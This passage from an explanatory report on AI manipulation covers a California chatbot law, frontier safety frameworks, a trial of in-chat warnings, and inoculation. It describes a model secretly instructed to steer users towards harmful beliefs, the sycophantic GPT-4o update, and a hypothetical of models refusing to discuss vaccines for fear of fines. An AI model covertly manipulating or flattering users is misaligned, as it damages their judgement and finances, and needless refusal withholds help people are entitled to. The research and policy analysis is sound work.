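Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Enforcement therefore doesn't depend on a busy regulator, but users must show that the violation injured them.

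The enacted law does not ban rewards designed to keep people using an app, although some summaries say it does. An app can therefore still answer a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" as long as it meets the law's other duties. Participants in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues became more attached through conversations of five to ten minutes a day, which would have been too short to trigger the three-hour reminder. Several duties apply only to users the operator "knows" are minors, which may discourage companies from finding out users' ages.

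The legislature weakened the law before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version required independent audits and a count of how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final version requires operators to report, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger, that the company has become better at noticing them, or that it has more users.

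Courts have had little chance to decide what companies owe their users. In January 2026, Google and an AI company settled a Florida mother's lawsuit linking her son's suicide to a chatbot. A settlement ends a dispute without a ruling that later courts could follow.

### What AI companies have promised

Several AI companies have published policies on the most severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its policy in September 2025. This category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

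Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets thresholds called critical capability levels. A model reaches one when it could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company tests a model before its first release and sets an alert threshold below the critical level. If the model reaches the alert threshold, experts estimate how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. The company can still sell a model that reaches the critical level if it judges that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

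In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" and says that the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are the basis for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Few companies have tested manipulation on so many people. But the results are hard to connect to a threshold for severe harm, because the experiments measured how many people changed their minds about invented funds and supplements, and nobody knows how large that number would have to be before a model could cause large-scale harm.

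Version 3.1 also introduced a lower level of concern for harm that is significant but not severe. It applies to weapons and to models that might escape human control, but not yet to manipulation. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, Google may take into account that competitors' models are equally capable and have few safeguards. This is partly reasonable, because withholding one model achieves little if people can use another. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower level but criticises Google for not specifying when outside experts would be involved or who could block a release.

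The manipulation threshold also covers only misuse, which the framework defines as harm by "threat actors". That leaves out cases such as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which came from OpenAI's own training. Google says its other safety practices address risks outside the framework, but those practices don't have the same published thresholds.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. Version 2, from April 2025, removed it, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The evidence on political persuasion gives this decision some support, since modest and mostly temporary shifts in opinion are much less severe than the catastrophes these frameworks exist to prevent. Fraud and emotional dependence are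 better reasons to keep the category, since their harm can last after the conversation's influence has faded.

Neither approach reaches models that anyone can download, such as the laptop-sized one that Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive.

### Warnings during the conversation

It may be possible to warn people about a manipulative system even if it can't be kept away from them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, reports the first substantial trial of warnings that name manipulative tactics during a chat. Its 488 American participants asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money. The model had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example that high-risk investments are generally worthwhile.

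The chat looked normal to 250 people. The other 238 saw a notice after the model's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the kind of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. People who clicked for more could see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden incentive it served. A summary modelled on a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

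People moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the model was promoting without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. This 12-point (78%) reduction is larger than the effect of most methods researchers have tried for making models more persuasive. People who saw the warnings also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.30.

People who received the warnings still didn't push back much. About 40% of their messages went along with the conversation, 28% disputed what the model said, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. So the warnings seem to have worked mostly by changing how people interpreted the replies. Their trust in the model's intentions fell more than their stated willingness to act on its advice.

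The trial's main weakness is that its warnings were based on the model's own plan, which a real fraudster won't supply. Before each reply, the model chose a tactic and an incentive, and the software copied them into the warning, so the warning could not be wrong about the plan. The researchers also tested whether a language model could recognise the tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, while the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. Commercial moderation filters had done no better at recognising romance-baiting.

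Even a good detector would produce many false alarms, because most replies are honest. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 18 manipulative replies and 98 honest ones, so fewer than one warning in six would be right. People who check a few warnings will soon stop reading them. The trial lasted only one session, too short for anyone to get used to the tags. In interviews before the trial, some people found a more prominent version overwhelming.

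The trial also could not show whether the warnings made people more discerning or only more suspicious, because every participant talked to a manipulative model. A notice that the chatbot could be manipulative might have reduced an honest chatbot's influence by 12 points too. The researchers had also picked topics on which people had moved furthest in an earlier study, so there was more influence for the warnings to remove.

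The company behind a chatbot could run such warnings because it can see the chatbot's instructions, but it would not want to reveal a hidden aim that it wrote itself. A browser or phone maker has less to hide, but would see only the text. A simpler measure would be to require companies to disclose any instruction to promote a product or opinion. This would need no detector, and an auditor could check it. The trial revealed the hidden incentives and the tactics together, so it can't show how much disclosing the incentives alone would have protected people. That is worth testing, since a hidden aim can influence people even without explicit tactics.

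### Training people to resist

Another option is to prepare people in advance, which psychologists call inoculation. People see a weak form of a misleading argument, along with a rebuttal, so that they recognise the full version later. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a 2010 review by John Banas and Stephen Rains that found average effects of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations for inoculation and forewarning. If these effects held for conversations with AI, people would move roughly 8 to 9 points less on the scale used in the trial.

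That is a generous assumption, because the review predates modern chatbots, and a chatbot can change its approach when the first one fails, which a leaflet or television advertisement can't. It is also uncertain how long the effect of a single lesson lasts. Knowing about language models is not enough by itself to spot them, since people who knew more about the technology did no better in the 15-minute Turing tests.

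Recognising an influence doesn't always weaken it. In experiments from 2013 by Sunita Sah and colleagues, disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest made people more likely to comply with advice they distrusted. One plausible reason is that turning down the advice after such a disclosure looks like an accusation. Training that only teaches people to name a tactic may also do little against guilt trips. People may also need practice in refusing, or an easy way to leave. Participants in the trial of warnings had to send at least seven messages, so they couldn't close the chat before then, which might have been the safest course.

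### The case against strict rules

Charities, doctors and politicians all use ordinary speech to persuade people to change what they do, often by appealing to their emotions, and banning this would hardly make a society freer. An AI that persuades a smoker to quit changes behaviour far more than most manipulative chatbots do. If companies fear large fines for influencing people, they may stop their models from discussing vaccines or conspiracy theories at all, and people would lose conversations that helped them.

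The European ban answers part of this objection because it doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an emotional appeal is outside the ban if the system is transparent and its information accurate. A wellbeing chatbot may encourage exercise, but it breaks the law if it exploits a user's vulnerability to push her into training without rest or water, in a way likely to injure her, and the provider has taken no suitable precautions. But the Forum also calls parts of the test highly subjective, and a company can't know in advance what a regulator will consider "appreciable" or "significant". No enforcement was reported in the ban's first year, so the greater danger at present seems to be that it does too little.

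Disclosure rules restrict speech much less than bans do. A fundraising chatbot that discloses it works for a charity can still present every argument for donating. The rules mainly burden harmless uses where disclosure would spoil the effect, such as fiction or research, and exceptions can cover those.

Criminals will ignore all of these duties, and can tell a model to deny being an AI. Labels might help them, because people who are used to seeing a notice on every lawful chatbot may assume that an unlabelled stranger is human. The duties are still justified for companion apps and shopping agents, because most people talk mainly to products from lawful companies, which respond to fines. But targets of romance-baiting scams need protection that works whether or not the stranger is honest. A bank, for example, can delay a large first payment to an unfamiliar investment platform without knowing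 who wrote the messages.
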